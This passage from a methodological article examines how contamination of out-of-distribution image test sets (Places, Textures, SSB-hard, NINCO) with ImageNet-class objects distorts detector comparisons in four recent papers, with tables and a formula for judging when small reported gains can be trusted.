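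Four papers, one from 2024 and three from 2025 and 2026, show different ways of handling the problem. Two of them test detectors built on vision-language models, which compare a picture with written labels. These two are *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) and the 2025 paper that introduced ImageNet-X.

| Paper | Places and SUN | Textures | SSB | NINCO | Mentions contamination |
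|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | In an appendix |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025 | In the supplement | Yes, with a warning | In the supplement | Yes | Yes |
| The ImageNet-X paper, 2025 | No | Yes | Hard half | Yes | No |
| *ICONIC-444*, 2026 | Places only | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of the four papers uses ImageNet-OOD in its main experiments. *ICONIC-444* uses Places and Textures only as OOD images for a food classifier, so their overlaps with ImageNet don't matter there.

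Four papers are too few to show how common each practice is, and they aren't a random sample. Two of them introduce benchmarks, and researchers who introduce a benchmark have more reason than most to look for faults in existing ones.

The ImageNet-X paper shows the risk of using a contaminated set without allowing for it. It pools SSB-hard and NINCO into a single "hard" test, on which the detector CLIPN-A ranks first with an AUROC of 82.5%, ahead of NegPrompt at 76.9%. On ImageNet-X the order reverses, with NegPrompt at 81.0% and CLIPN-A at 77.1%. The paper concludes that no detector is best under every kind of shift.

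Contamination could also have contributed to the reversal. Of the pooled images, 37% are contaminated, so CLIPN-A's 5.6-point lead would disappear on the clean images if its AUROC on the contaminated ones were 15 points higher than NegPrompt's. CLIPN-A's pooled AUROC of 82.5% is slightly above the 81.4% that an error-free detector would get if it scored ID objects like ordinary ID images. CLIPN-A therefore probably gains something by rejecting ID objects, but nobody has measured whether it gains more than NegPrompt does. The ImageNet-X result can't settle this, because both its ID classes and its OOD images are different.

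### Leaving out sets above a threshold

Rabinowitz and colleagues kept every test set with more than 20% contamination out of the main part of their COSTARR paper. They put the results for Places, SUN and both halves of SSB in the supplement, where readers can still compare them with earlier work.

A 20% threshold is simple to apply, but Textures is too close to it to classify with confidence. The audit's estimate for Textures without its four overlapping patterns is 20.0%, with a margin of about 4 points, so the true share could be on either side. Rabinowitz and colleagues kept Textures but warned readers not to read too much into results on it or on OpenImage-O. They describe both as having 20% overlap, although the audit found 4.9% for OpenImage-O.

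Contamination of 20% is also enough to distort a comparison between two detectors. If the shares of ID-object images they accept differ by 20 percentage points, that alone shifts the gap between their FPR95 scores by 4 points.

Whether COSTARR beats its main rival, PostMax, depends partly on the test set. PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the two methods' overall accuracy on known and unknown images, at a threshold chosen in advance on separate data. COSTARR beats PostMax on NINCO with all five networks they tried, but loses to it on Places with four of them. With one network, they looked at every Places image that COSTARR accepted and PostMax rejected, and found that all of them closely resembled ImageNet training images.

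Leaving out Places therefore helps the team's own detector. A researcher could hide bad results by choosing a threshold after seeing them. This is less of a concern here because the contamination estimates came from someone else's audit and the unfavourable results are in the supplement.

Contamination can also do damage before the test begins. An earlier protocol used SSB-hard images as the unknowns when choosing each detector's threshold. An ID object labelled as unknown then pushes the threshold up, and the detector goes on to reject more genuine ID images. Rabinowitz and colleagues used OpenImage-O for this step instead and published both versions. These are the accuracies on NINCO:

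| Network and detector | Threshold from SSB-hard | Threshold from OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PostMax | 45.2% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50, COSTARR | 62.7% | 69.3% |
| Hiera-H, PostMax | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Hiera-H, COSTARR | 78.2% | 78.8% |

Changing the validation images cuts COSTARR's lead on ResNet-50 from 17.5 points to 7. Part of that drop must be due to SSB-hard's clean images, which are also harder to tell from ID images than OpenImage-O's are. The choice of validation images matters much less with Hiera-H, a stronger network.

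### Reporting the problem but keeping the sets

Chen and colleagues improved on NegLabel, a detector that gives a vision-language model two lists of labels. One contains the ID classes, and the other contains WordNet words that are unlike them. The detector rejects an image that matches the second list better. Chen and colleagues added invented labels to that list, each made from an adjective and a broad noun, such as "white creature" or "communal place". They tested the result on Huang and Li's four sets:

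| Test set | FPR95, NegLabel | FPR95, with the new labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.91% | 1.54% | 0.37 |
| SUN | 20.53% | 13.66% | 6.87 |
| Places | 35.59% | 29.32% | 6.27 |
| Textures | 43.56% | 25.52% | 18.04 |
| Average | 25.40% | 17.51% | 7.89 |

Chen and colleagues write in their main text that Huang and Li selected the categories to prevent overlap with ImageNet-1K. In an appendix, however, Chen and colleagues report that the images their detector wrongly accepted include a man skiing in the Places class "ski slope" and part of a zebra in the Textures class "striped". They say the model was right to answer "ski" and "zebra", and that the field needs more accurate test sets, which they leave for future work. They do not adjust their scores.

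More than half of the average gain comes from Textures, and that part seems to depend on one word, "pattern". Chen and colleagues repeated the test 15 times with random selections from their 14 broad nouns. FPR95 on Textures was 21% to 24% in the six runs that included "pattern" and 41% to 46% in the other nine, which is about the same as NegLabel's. The gain on Textures is useful to someone who expects pictures of patterns, but it is little evidence of better detection on other unfamiliar images.

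Labels of this kind could also lead the detector to reject ID objects. A close-up of a zebra is a striped pattern, and a hayfield is a landscape, another of the 14 nouns. The appendix shows this happening on ordinary ID images. The model matched a spiral staircase, which ImageNet labels "coil", to "helter-skelter structure". If such an image were in Places or Textures, the test would count its rejection as a success. The detector accepted the zebra, so this doesn't always happen, but the paper does not report how often it does.

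### Photographing a new dataset

*ICONIC-444*, released by company and university researchers in January 2026, contains 3,132,406 images in 444 classes. All were taken with a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, and none came from the web. A vibrating conveyor separates small objects such as nuts, grains or bits of glass and feeds them onto a chute. A camera photographs each one as it falls past a blue background, and software crops the picture to the object.

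This prevents incidental contamination, because the picture contains nothing else. To prevent categorical contamination, the team chose mutually exclusive classes, ran one class through the machine at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. They also trained classifiers to flag suspicious images, which people then inspected.

The dataset has 387 food classes and 57 others. The team defined four tasks, whose ID classes are, respectively, 7 kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 undamaged foods. For each task, the near-OOD images show other foods and the far-OOD images show things like stones and glass.

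Nobody could audit this dataset by eye the way Bitterwolf and colleagues audited Places. Most people cannot tell 12 varieties of wheat apart, so the labels depend on the seed suppliers' quality controls. These labels are probably more reliable than those of web photographs, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

Detectors still make many mistakes on the new images. The best of 22 detectors is GRAM, which measures how features in the network's intermediate layers vary together. It has a near-OOD FPR95 of 35.7%, averaged over the four tasks and two networks, compared with 68.8% for MSP. Contamination therefore cannot be the only reason detectors do badly on near-OOD tests.

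The results don't carry over directly to ImageNet, however, so a clean test of sorting nuts cannot replace one on everyday photographs. Detectors that use a network's features do best on *ICONIC-444*, while methods that modify the network's features or weights do relatively better on ImageNet. The team attributes this difference to the uniform, single-object pictures in *ICONIC-444*.

### When to trust a gain of a few points

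Suppose a new detector lowers FPR95 by $G$ on a set with a contaminated share $p$. If it accepts $\Delta f$ fewer of the clean images and $\Delta a$ fewer of the contaminated ones, both as shares of their own group, then

$$G = (1-p)\,\Delta f + p\,\Delta a$$

Only $\Delta f$ is an improvement. The whole gain could come from rejecting ID objects if $\Delta a$ is as large as $G/p$. For a gain of 3 points, this means:

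| Test set | Extra share of ID-object images the detector would have to reject |
|---|---|
| Places | 5% |
| SSB-hard | 7% |
| Textures | 12% |
| OpenImage-O | 61% |
| iNaturalist plants | Impossible (120%) |

Eleven detectors using the same network accepted different shares of the Species images that contain ID objects, and these shares differed by up to 22 points. Differences of 5 or 7 points are therefore unremarkable, and a 3-point gain on Places or SSB-hard is weak evidence by itself. A 3-point gain on OpenImage-O is almost certainly real, apart from sampling error.

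By this standard, Chen and colleagues' 6.27-point gain on Places could come entirely from rejecting another 11% of the images with ID objects. Their final FPR95 on Places, 29.32%, implies that the detector rejects at least half of those images. Their 18-point gain on Textures would require rejecting another 70% of the images with ID objects, which is implausible, so much of that gain must come from images without ID objects.

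Even a nearly clean test set stops being useful once detectors are good enough. NegLabel accepts 1.91% of the iNaturalist plant pictures as ID, but about 2.5% of all the pictures in the set show an ID object. Most of the acceptances counted as errors could therefore be correct, and a newer detector that accepts only 1.54% could simply be recognising fewer ID objects.

Contamination does not make most published gains false. In the before-and-after comparisons, it usually made the better detector's lead look smaller, so a reported gain may well be too low. A gain is much easier to believe if the same detector, on the same network, also improves on NINCO. A gain that appears on Places and SUN but not on NINCO needs to be checked against the images.

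### What comparability costs

Keeping the old sets lets researchers compare a new detector with many earlier ones without running them again. Chen and colleagues' main table gives results for 15 earlier methods on the same four sets. Researchers who dropped those sets would need working code for every earlier method, and sometimes no suitable code exists.

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran into this problem with COMBOOD, a detector they could not reproduce in their test system. They copied its published AUROCs for ResNet-50, which did not include NINCO:

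| Test set | COMBOOD | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 86.6% | 91.0% |
| Textures | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| NINCO | Not available | 81.6% |

COMBOOD beats the other method only on Textures, the most contaminated of the three test sets on which the two can be compared. If 20% of the Textures images show an ID object, COMBOOD can reach an AUROC of 97.0% only by scoring those images below ordinary ID images at least 85% of the time. Its lead may therefore come partly from rejecting images of ID objects, but measuring how much would require its scores on individual images.

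Researchers who can run the code for competing methods can test on both old and new sets. Adding NINCO takes little extra compute, because it has only about an eighth as many images as SSB-hard and detectors like these need no retraining. Reporting both results allows comparison with earlier papers and shows whether a gain holds on images free of training-class objects.
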